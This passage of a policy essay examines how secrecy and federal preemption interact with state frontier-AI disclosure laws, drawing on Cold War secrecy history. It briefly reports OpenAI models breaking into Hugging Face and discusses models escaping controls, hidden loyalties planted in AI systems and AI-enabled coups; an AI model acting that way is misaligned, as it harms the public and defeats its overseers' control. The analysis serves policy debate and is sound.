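The federal government would still find out. Defence contractors must normally report to the Defence Department within 72 hours any cyber incident that affects sensitive defence information, and this break-in would probably count. If so, the department would learn of it about as quickly as New York was supposed to. But the department is the company's customer and may want the work to continue.

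Letting a federal reporting standard replace the states' own would not solve the problem. New York would still get a copy of each report, but its staff could not read classified ones, and California might receive no reports.

The engineer could give the full story to the inspector general through a secure channel. She might have trouble reaching her own company's board, because the company could not include her complaint in its quarterly reports to directors who lacked a clearance. She couldn't give the Attorney General any classified facts, and even telling him that the company had missed a report might reveal classified information.

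### Conflicts that remain after redaction

A federal programme has allowed some state officials to obtain security clearances since 2010, so a few people at the Office of Emergency Services or DIGIT could in principle read classified reports. But the federal government would decide who received a clearance and who needed to know about a particular incident, and an agency that wanted to hide a failure could refuse access on either ground.

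If the reason for a redaction is secret, the company may write only "removed for national security". Readers can't tell whether it is protecting a secret or hiding an embarrassing test. The Attorney General could ask for the original, but may not be able to read it if it is classified.

Illinois lets developers keep sensitive documents on their premises during an outside audit. That protects trade secrets, but an auditor still needs a security clearance to read classified documents. Few people are likely to have a clearance, experience with frontier models and no financial tie to the company.

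Pressure for outside checks is growing. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for giving independent evaluators access to developers' internal systems. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that California has passed laws setting up independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors. The November recommendations would go further by requiring independent testing during training, when a model's methods are newest and most valuable to a rival. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Shutting down a model that the Defense Department relied on would cause a much sharper conflict than requiring a report does.

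**Hidden models.** A report that a model misbehaved during internal use reveals that the model exists. For ordinary commercial models, that is already hard to keep secret. Freedom Bunker relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic hold unreleased models far more capable than anything they sell. The Axios report also says that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he presented in November. A confidential report to a state would add little to what rivals can learn from the companies' own announcements.

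An intelligence agency might classify the existence of a model built specially for it. Even an entry in an anonymised yearly total could then reveal something, because so few companies do this work.

State agencies will hold reports from every covered developer, which makes their systems an attractive target for theft. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to take "all necessary precautions" to protect reports about internal use, while New York requires "all reasonable precautions". A thief who copied several years of these reports could compare the companies' progress, even if no single report revealed much.

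Moving the reports to Washington would not make them safe. Aschenbrenner's own list of successful foreign spying includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the federal government. States can reduce the damage from a theft by collecting only what they need. The incident form already does this by asking for a short description, although the state can learn less from a shorter report.

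### When redaction defeats the duty

Secrecy could also make the disclosure laws ineffective without anyone suspending them. Developers decide what to cut from their published documents, and "national security" and "trade secrets" are broad grounds for doing so. The law allows only necessary redactions, but companies have commercial reasons to interpret "necessary" loosely, and they can cite the same grounds to hide a weak safety test as to protect a real secret.

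When Protect Democracy asked for the federal government's secret testing framework, it received pages that Marcus found almost entirely blacked out, but it had a legal right to ask and could sue. Readers of a redacted safety framework have no such right under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because only the state attorneys general can enforce those laws. A reader who suspects an improper redaction can complain to the attorney general, as the Midas Project did about OpenAI's safety rules, and hope for an investigation.

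Federal contracts could hide more information from the state than redaction does. A redacted document shows that something is missing, but a company that relies on SB 53's contract exception doesn't have to say that it is doing so. Each new defence contract could therefore hide some of a developer's work from the state. This could happen without the company intending it, because its lawyers could advise it to stay silent whenever a contract was unclear.

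Some of the evidence needed to weigh this risk against the danger of helping a rival does not exist yet, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the RAISE Act has not taken effect. But in the espionage that Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and his co-authors, and Clayton describe, spies hacked devices, recruited employees or copied code. None of it depended on a published safety document or a report to a state. Stricter security inside companies would address those methods directly, and the states could keep their reporting rules.

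The danger that secrecy will defeat the duty to disclose is easier to see, because the laws already contain exceptions. California's Attorney General says OpenAI withheld incidents even when he issued subpoenas, though the company says it cooperated. That dispute did not depend on a claim of national security, and a developer with classified contracts would have a stronger reason to refuse his demands.

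The conflict would become much harder to manage if the government classified most frontier research or took it over. Developers would still have to publish their frameworks, but they couldn't describe their most important models. State officials would receive reports about older commercial models, and the engineers who understood the newest ones could discuss them only with people who had clearances.

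## Can the federal government override the state laws, and has it tried?

Congress could override the California, New York and Illinois disclosure laws by passing a statute, but it had not done so by early December 2026. President Trump can't repeal them himself. His administration has gone to court over a Colorado law, lobbied against a bill in Utah, and asked Congress for a national standard. In public, supporters of these efforts have mostly cited cost and conflicting rules, not a need for secrecy.

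### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a state law must give way when the two conflict. Lawyers call this preemption.

Congress can override state laws by passing a statute with a clause that forbids states to regulate a subject. If the clause sets a ceiling, states can't require more than the federal standard. If it sets a floor, it overrides only state laws that are weaker than the federal standard.

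Federal law can also displace a state law without such a clause, if a company can't obey both or if the state law obstructs Congress's goals. For example, a state can't make a developer reveal classified facts. But no federal statute sets general safety duties for frontier developers, so SB 53 has little federal law to conflict with. Sometimes Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that states can't add their own rules, as it did with nuclear safety. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that California could halt new nuclear plants, because the state's reasons were economic rather than about safety.

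States also can't regulate the federal government itself. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Supreme Court overturned a Post Office driver's conviction for driving without a state licence. But a state can usually regulate federal contractors if it treats them like other companies and does not obstruct their federal work. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Court struck down a law that made it easier for federal contract workers at the Hanford nuclear site to win compensation, because the law singled out federal work. SB 53 does not, since it covers frontier developers whether or not they work for the government. A state order to shut down a model that the Defense Department was using would be much easier to challenge.

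A federal agency can preempt state law with a binding rule, but only if Congress has given it power over the subject. A statement of the agency's opinion carries much less weight. In the introduction to a 2006 rule on drug labels, the Food and Drug Administration said that its approval of a label overrode certain lawsuits under state law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to that view, partly because the agency had not given the states a chance to comment.

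An executive order is an instruction to federal officials. It can't override a state statute unless the president is using a power that the Constitution or Congress gave him. In 2005 President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply with an International Court of Justice ruling about Mexican prisoners who had not been told of their right to contact their consulate. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that the memorandum did not bind Texas. President Trump can therefore order the Justice Department to sue California over SB 53, but the law stays in force unless a court or Congress acts.

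### What the administration and Congress have tried

Congress rejected the broadest proposal, a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for money that a federal broadband programme provides for purposes other than building networks. Alan Butler, who leads the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State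 AI*, 2026).

The administration next targeted HB 286, a Utah bill that would have enacted an AI Transparency Act. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican state representative who used to work at Google. The bill used the same computing threshold as SB 53 and would have made large developers publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 15 days. It would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable".

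The letter had no legal force, but HB 286 did not become law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, writes instead that Fiefia withdrew it. Fiefia plans to bring it back in the coming session. Opposing the White House on this issue did not prevent him from beating a sitting state senator in a Republican primary in June, with 69.5% of the vote.

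On 20 March the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Because it was only a request, the framework did not override any state laws.

xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement before any court had ruled, so the suits set no precedent on whether the federal government can defeat a state AI law in court. EPIC said the new law removed important safety and testing requirements.

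On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement's theory, federal law overrides a statute like Colorado's "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The commission avoided one of the Food and Drug Administration's mistakes by inviting comments, but a policy statement does not bind anyone the way a rule does. The theory would be awkward to use against SB 53, because that law's ban on misleading safety claims resembles the FTC's own ban on deception.

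Broadband Breakfast's two accounts of the year's preemption efforts, both dated 29 November, mention no suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A company could sue without relying on preemption by arguing that the First Amendment protects it from having to publish a safety framework. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that a First Amendment challenge was likely to succeed against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose facts about testing and safety practices, and courts usually treat such requirements more leniently than requirements to make statements on controversial subjects.

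xAI has already used a similar argument against a different California law, which requires developers to summarise the data they used for training. In a suit filed in December 2025, it claimed that the state was both compelling its speech and taking its trade secrets. Those secrets are commercial, and the company was not claiming to protect information on the government's behalf.

### The first federal draft

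Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would have stopped states from regulating certain AI matters for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the clause could displace all three state frontier laws.

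On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze. They expected technology companies to use the freeze to challenge state laws in court. After seven weeks of comments, the two sponsors produced a narrower bill about frontier models, according to a release from Trahan's office carried by Capitol Releases.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

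Obernolte introduced this bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws, but sorts developers by both revenue and spending on AI over the previous 36 months:

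- Every frontier developer would publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would also publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, register with the government, and send summaries of the risks from internal use.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. This organisation would report at least every six months.

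A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the reports, license the verifiers and set minimum requirements for frameworks. California, by contrast, lets each developer choose its own safety thresholds.

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is wider than California's. It includes any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control over a model, even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face attack, which California officials said did not meet their threshold, would probably qualify. A developer that broke the rules could face a penalty of $1 million for each day of each violation.

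State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports and sue developers under the federal law. But their access would depend on regulations that the bill permits but does not require the Under Secretary to write, so a reluctant official might delay them. If the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, a court would have to pause the state's case. A federal administration could therefore take over a case that a state was pursuing more aggressively.

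### Secrecy and whistleblowers in the bill

The FRONTIER Act would let developers redact published documents for the same reasons the state laws allow, including national security. Developers would have to send the unredacted version to the Under Secretary, whereas California and New York only require them to keep it. An official could also check whether a developer or its verifier had removed too much from a published verification report, reading the original in private if necessary. A state attorney general who had opted in could ask for this review, but the Under Secretary would make the decision.

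The bill also allows a developer to delay publishing a transparency report when it supplies a model under confidentiality terms for security or national security reasons. The developer must send the report to the Under Secretary and publish it when deploying the model without those terms. If a company built a model for an intelligence agency and never offered it to anyone else, the public might never see a report. The provision could also cover a limited release to selected companies, such as Anthropic's early release of Mythos, if its confidentiality terms were for security reasons.

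The bill would exempt verification reports from the federal Freedom of Information Act. It does not create the same exemption for incident reports, but the Under Secretary would have to restrict access to them, and the act's existing exemptions for trade secrets and classified information could still apply. Congress and the president would receive anonymised yearly summaries of incidents, which the bill does not require anyone to publish.

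The word "classified" appears in the bill only in a provision that lets the Commerce Secretary attach a secret annex to notices to Congress. The bill doesn't explain what a developer should do if an incident report would contain classified facts, or how the department should handle such facts in a report that a state attorney general has requested. Like SB 53, it excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, but it has no exception for federal contracts.

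The bill has no whistleblower protections. The June draft included them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Without them, a worker who reported a legal but dangerous practice would have to rely on state law or wait for Congress to pass S. 1792, the separate whistleblower bill.

### What Section 9(b) would do to the states

Section 9(b) would forbid states to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

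1. telling a state, the public or anyone else about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them
2. outside audits and verification
3. reporting incidents to a government body

These areas cover almost everything that SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require of developers. Unlike the June draft, the section has no time limit.

The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean only obligations that a state creates after Congress passes the bill, which would leave the existing laws alone. But the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names all three state laws as examples of what the clause targets. A judge might consider that summary but would give more weight to the words of the act.

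If the clause did displace the existing laws, states could lose their powers months before the federal duties took full effect. The bill does not delay the start of Section 9, but it would give developers a year to publish their federal frameworks and the Under Secretary 180 days to set up incident reporting.

The clause also protects more companies than the bill regulates. It defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no computing threshold. So a state could not require catastrophic risk disclosures from a smaller developer, even though the federal bill would not require them either.

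States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, as well as rules on child safety, businesses' use of AI, and the states' own purchases. California's current suit against OpenAI relies on its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, so the state would have a good argument for continuing it. California's general whistleblower law should also survive. It covers reports of federal violations, so an employee could rely on it when reporting a breach of the FRONTIER Act.

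It is less clear whether Section 9(b) bars SB 53's own whistleblower chapter. Protecting employees is not one of the three listed areas, and the disclosure clause covers information that a developer gives out, not what its staff reveal. But a company might argue that the duty to run an internal reporting channel is part of how it manages catastrophic risk and is therefore barred.

### The power to suspend a model

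Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The order would last at most 45 days and could lapse sooner if the developer asked for a hearing. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. A company that disobeyed an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to 10 years.

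The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones. The public might therefore not learn that the government had stopped a model for several weeks. Four congressional committees would receive a copy of every order within three days.

Section 8 would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit might have prevented an order like the one that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. But officials could try to avoid it by giving another reason, such as foreign espionage. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic relied partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence services.

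### The change to a floor

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would change Section 9(b) to floor preemption. State laws that protect the public more than the federal act would survive, and weaker ones would be preempted. In her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, she promised the full text later, but it had not appeared by 29 November.

The missing text matters because a court would need to know how to compare a state law with the federal one. California's 15-day reporting deadline is plainly weaker than the bill's 72 hours. New York's penalties are harder to compare. The RAISE Act allows up to $3 million for a repeated violation. The bill's penalty is $1 million but grows daily, so it would exceed New York's maximum on the fourth day. If courts compared whole statutes instead of single provisions, a state law could lose its strongest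 rule because the rest of it was weaker.

According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the revised bill would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan might advance the bill without Obernolte.

The original bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House, enough to pass Trahan's version there. They will have 56 in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate. Neither majority is large enough to override a presidential veto, and a federal floor would therefore need Republican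 support.

### The reasons people give for preemption

The table lists eight public statements by officials and by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. The list is not complete.

| Who, and when | What they wanted | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA's economist, November 2025 | Federal preemption | Cost to the economy and lost tax revenue |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Lawsuits against state laws | Differing state rules, burdens on companies, compelled speech, US leadership |
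| White House letter to Utah, February 2026 | An end to HB 286 | None in the published sentence |
| White House framework, March 2026 | A national standard | Burdens on companies |
| CCIA letter to Connecticut's governor, May 2026 | A veto of a state AI bill | Differing state rules |
| FTC, July 2026 | Preemption of laws like Colorado's | Conflict with federal regulation |
| Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Limits on state rules for developers | Differing state rules, clarity for developers, US leadership |
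| CCIA's chief executive, December 2026 | One national standard | Conflicting rules, costs for small businesses |

Four of the eight cite differing state rules, and four cite costs or burdens. Only the executive order raises speech rights. It told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. None of the eight cites a need to keep AI information secret from a rival country.

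The public record doesn't show that the push for preemption began as an effort to protect secrets. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, as saying that the bill would protect Americans, give developers clear rules, and ensure that the country "remains the global leader in AI". But he was arguing for uniform rules, and his bill would require more disclosure than California does. Officials may have private reasons, and the published part of the letter to Utah doesn't show whether they do.

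### The argument over one rulebook

Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, wants companies to have one standard to follow in all 50 states. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, he pointed to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they can collect to do it. He also warned that states could define AI products differently, and that small businesses might withdraw from states where the rules were too hard to follow.

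His association estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The association also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025.

These arguments are much weaker for the frontier laws than for state AI laws in general. The three state statutes are largely alike, and they cover developers that can afford lawyers, not small businesses that use someone else's model. The statutes do differ on points such as reporting deadlines and Illinois's audit, but a company could handle most of these differences by following the strictest rule everywhere.

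Fiefia defends the states as "laboratories of democracy" that act when Congress does not. He objects to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI." But he also said the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of issues such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. That division would put the main subject of SB 53 and of his own bill under federal control.

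Butler accepts that a federal law could bring consistency, as long as Congress matches the strongest state protections. Courts could then resolve any direct conflicts in the usual way. Floor preemption comes close to this position, but it gives the industry less than it wants because states could still add stricter rules.

Some safety advocates think a strong federal law would be worth some loss of state power. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the July version of the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", although he said it still had flaws. The bill's incident reporting and verification rules are stronger than California's, but passing that version would also enact Section 9(b) as originally written. The states would then depend on federal officials to enforce the rules and share what they learned.

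## What does secrecy cost in safety and accountability?

When the US government kept its nuclear programme secret, officials hid embarrassing facts as well as military ones, and Soviet spies still obtained the bomb's design. Several researchers now argue that developing the most advanced AI in secret would cause similar problems, because fewer people could notice a mistake or object to a decision.

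### The radiation experiments

On 1 January 1947 the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. It inherited reports on experiments in which doctors had injected hospital patients with radioactive materials. According to the Nuclear Museum, between April 1945 and July 1947 doctors injected 18 people with plutonium, six with uranium, five with polonium and at least one with americium. In the plutonium tests, scientists wanted to learn how to estimate the amount left in the body from the amount excreted.

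In December 1946 a Manhattan Project medical officer recommended releasing one of the plutonium reports because it revealed nothing that the rules protected. An AEC official overruled him two months later. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report* (1995) quotes the official, who warned that the report's "coldly scientific manner" would have a very poor effect on the public, and that the government could face "a devastating lawsuit" unless the doctors had the right legal documents.

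On 17 April 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) told the agency's office at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to classify as Secret any document that referred to human experiments and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". His memo, reproduced in *U.S. AEC document* (Valtin, 2012), does not mention national security. It exempts documents about medical treatments that benefit patients and states that the AEC's general manager had prohibited further experiments of this kind.

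For at least two years, insurance and public relations officials reviewed medical papers before the Atomic Energy Commission released them. In 1948 the insurance staff thought one paper "might arouse some claim consciousness on the part of former employees". A medical adviser proposed leaving papers unclassified only if, among other things, they would not cause "mass hysteria" among employees or the public. Meanwhile the agency said publicly that it limited secrecy to national security matters.

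President Clinton appointed the advisory committee in January 1994, after newspapers reported on the experiments. It found that the government had sponsored about 4,000 of them between 1944 and 1974. Most used small doses of radioactive tracers that were unlikely to harm anyone, and the research contributed significantly to medicine. The committee accepted that some secrecy was justified, and found that officials rarely classified research on people from about 1950. The cover-up therefore hid a small part of the programme, but in that part doctors had most clearly wronged their patients.

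Secrecy also weakened the AEC's attempts to prevent more abuses. In two letters in 1947, its general manager, Carroll Wilson, set conditions for experiments on patients, including a prospect of benefit and the patient's informed consent. The AEC told few of its researchers about these conditions, and the committee found little evidence that anyone enforced them. But officials used them to decide what to declassify, so experiments that broke the new rules stayed hidden. A later report on the plutonium injections provided the data for widely used safety procedures, but the public could not obtain the report until 1971.

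In December 1949 the government deliberately released radioactive iodine from its Hanford plant in Washington State. The test, known as the Green Run, was meant to develop ways of detecting Soviet nuclear activity, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. Officials had a real military reason to hide the test, but people living downwind could not take precautions and did not learn of it until 1986.

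Late disclosure made the damage hard to repair. During the inquiry, the Department of Energy had 3.2 million cubic feet of surviving records, many of them poorly catalogued, in dozens of places. The committee found only fragments of information about most of the experiments. Witnesses told it that the government had kept secrets from the American public, not from the enemy. According to the American Institute of Physics, the committee recommended compensating people whose participation the government had deliberately concealed to avoid liability or embarrassment.

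The committee also considered a more sympathetic explanation. Some officials may have believed that bad publicity itself threatened national security, because public outcry could stop a programme the country needed. An official who thinks the United States must lead in AI could reason the same way about a report of a model escaping its controls.

### An accident report that no judge had read

The state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court, comes from a case about a plane crash. On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia. Nine people died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force said that releasing it would harm national security, and refused to show it even to the trial judge in private. The judge therefore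 treated the government's negligence as proved and awarded the widows $225,000.

In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed that decision by 6 votes to 3. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that judges must not leave control over evidence to the "caprice of executive officers". But he accepted the Air Force's claim without seeing the report, because a report on a flight testing secret equipment might well mention that equipment. He added that the widows could have questioned the surviving crew members instead. The widows later settled for $170,000.

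The Air Force declassified the report in 1996, and the daughter of one of the engineers found it in 2000. According to the ABA Journal's *March 9, 1953* (2015), it contained little about the mission and showed that poor maintenance had caused the engine fire. *1948 Georgia USAF Boeing B-29 crash*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, instead reports that the investigators could not positively establish the cause, but concluded that the plane was "not considered safe for flight" because the Air Force had not carried out two technical orders.

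The families went back to court and accused the government of defrauding the Supreme Court, but they lost. In *Herring v. United States*, Aldisert (2005) held for a federal appeals court that the Air Force's claim could reasonably cover the workings of the B-29 as well as the secret equipment. He pointed out that the report named the electronics squadron and gave the altitude the mission required, and that these details might have interested a Soviet spy. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher (2008) told the Senate that the executive branch had misled the courts in the original case.

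Whichever of them is right, a judge could have read the report in private, removed the squadron's name, and given the widows the findings on maintenance. The Supreme Court instead let the Air Force withhold both.

The government also had a safety argument. According to the Department of Justice's *Herring v. United States*, government lawyers in the original case mainly claimed that the executive branch could withhold any document if it thought the public interest required it. In support, they argued that airmen might say less to accident investigators if their statements could end up in court. In 1984 the Supreme Court recognised a privilege for accident investigation reports. The same reasoning supports the confidential incident reports that California and New York require, because an AI developer may admit more to a regulator than to the public, but it is a much weaker reason for hiding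 an accident from the regulator.

The privilege has since become harder to overcome. The Congressional Research Service's *The State Secrets Privilege* describes a recent Supreme Court ruling that courts can't reject a claim of privilege on the ground that the classified information already appears to be public, if the government has neither confirmed nor denied it. An AI employee who relied on press reports about a classified incident could therefore lose that evidence too.

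### How many secrets the government keeps

Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's Pentagon Papers case against the newspapers, later wrote that there was "massive overclassification". He thought that the people who classified documents worried mainly about embarrassment, as The New York Review of Books recounts.

Congress set up a bipartisan commission on government secrecy in 1994, led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. The Moynihan Commission found in its unanimous March 1997 report that about two million federal employees and one million people in private industry could classify information, mostly by copying markings from existing secrets into new documents. Officials were creating about 400,000 new Top Secret items a year, and the government held more than 1.5 billion pages of classified records over 25 years old.

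Moynihan described secrecy as a form of regulation that controls what citizens may know rather than what they must do, and the public usually can't see the rules. Officials risk punishment for classifying too little but hardly ever for classifying too much.

The commission also argued that overclassification makes real secrets less safe, because people who see harmless documents marked Secret stop taking the mark seriously, and guards have to spread their effort over far more material. It proposed a law requiring officials to weigh the benefit of disclosure before classifying anything, and normally ending secrecy after ten years, but Congress did not pass it. The commission's figures are almost 30 years old and cover the whole government, so they can't show how much AI information officials would classify, but the incentives it described have not changed much.

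### What secrecy achieved against Soviet spies

Secrecy kept Germany and Japan from learning much about the Manhattan Project. It failed against the Soviet Union, a wartime ally whose agents worked inside the project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico with a British team cleared for the work. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, was 19 when he first contacted the Soviets. They separately described the plutonium bomb to the Soviets, and the first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, closely copied the American design.

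American officials disagreed about how long their lead would last. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought after the war that the Soviets might need as long as 20 years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, had told the Secretary of War in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the bombing of Hiroshima. As late as July 1949, the CIA thought the most likely date was mid-1953.

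Spying probably accounted for a small part of that error. In 1951 a congressional committee estimated that spies had saved the Soviet programme at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway later put the saving at one to two years. By either estimate, perfect secrecy would have delayed the Soviet bomb until about 1951. The Soviets' hardest problem was finding and processing enough uranium, which stolen drawings could not solve.

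A later American experiment supports this view. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only public information. Within about three years they produced a design the laboratory considered workable, so the design was not the main obstacle for a country without nuclear material.

The secrecy around the American bomb project also revealed information to the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, a general history of the project that left out the design of the weapon. One edition mentioned that a by-product could shut down a nuclear reactor, and the next edition omitted the passage. Soviet translators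 compared the two and noticed the omission. A rival could compare successive versions of an AI developer's redacted safety framework in the same way.

Secrecy nearly caused an accident within the Manhattan Project. Richard Feynman, a physicist at Los Alamos, recalled that workers at Oak Ridge were handling enriched uranium in water without knowing that water greatly reduces the amount needed for a chain reaction. Nobody had told them, because they were not supposed to know what the uranium was for. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain. He told the Army that his laboratory could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the workers understood the danger, and the officer in charge agreed.

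Government leaders were sometimes uninformed too. From the late 1940s, Army codebreakers read Soviet messages that identified spies, including Hall. Moynihan concluded that military officials never told President Truman about the decoded messages, although some historians doubt this. Prosecutors never charged Hall, partly because a trial would have exposed the codebreaking. Officials kept the messages secret from the public until 1995, long after the Soviets had learned of the operation from their agents.

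### The case against building AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo gave up the right to keep his OpenAI equity so that he could criticise the company. In April 2025 he published *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every intellectual task. He expects that a company could build one within a few years and would keep it secret for some months while using it to design more powerful systems.

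During those months, he argues, perhaps a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether the system could be trusted. Company leaders and selected executive branch officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. If this group made a mistake, people could lose control of the system. Even if the group succeeded, a very small number of people would control the most powerful technology in the world, and nobody outside that circle would be able to bargain with them.

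Kokotajlo used to think openness would make things worse by encouraging a race that the least careful developer might win. He changed his mind because he came to think a broad scientific community would find more problems than a small team in a hurry. His argument requires outsiders to know what the newest systems can do and why their developers think they are safe, but it does not require anyone to publish model weights.

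Whether he is right depends partly on how much a rival would gain from that knowledge. A company that learns of a breakthrough elsewhere may hurry, even if it doesn't learn the method. But American companies already race one another, and their staff talk and change jobs, so secrecy may hide much less from competitors than from the public.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, deals with the second danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and enough of them can refuse to stop the attempt. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would no longer need their consent. The paper identifies three ways in which this could happen:

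- A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to that person alone.
- Someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems that other people then rely on.
- A small group could get exclusive access to the abilities that matter most in a coup, such as planning, weapons design and hacking.

Secrecy makes it easier to build hidden loyalties into a model and to keep exclusive access to its abilities. A hidden loyalty is more likely to survive if the only people who examine the model are colleagues of the person who planted it, and outsiders can't object to exclusive access if they don't know the abilities exist. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers share information about capabilities, let several groups use them, and have models audited for secret loyalties. They also want strong security, since an intruder could plant a loyalty or steal a model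 and use it for a coup. Their position is therefore compatible with hiding much of what Aschenbrenner wants to hide.

This argument is more speculative than the evidence from the 1940s. No one has seized a country with AI, and it is uncertain how soon AI systems could replace an army's officers. But the argument does not require bad intentions at the start, because a project that Congress created to protect national security could give the same power to whoever ran it later.

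*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) considers merging American AGI development into a single project. It argues that the effects on security and on the race with China could be good or bad, but that a merger would make concentrated power more likely because it would remove competitors who might notice what the project was doing.

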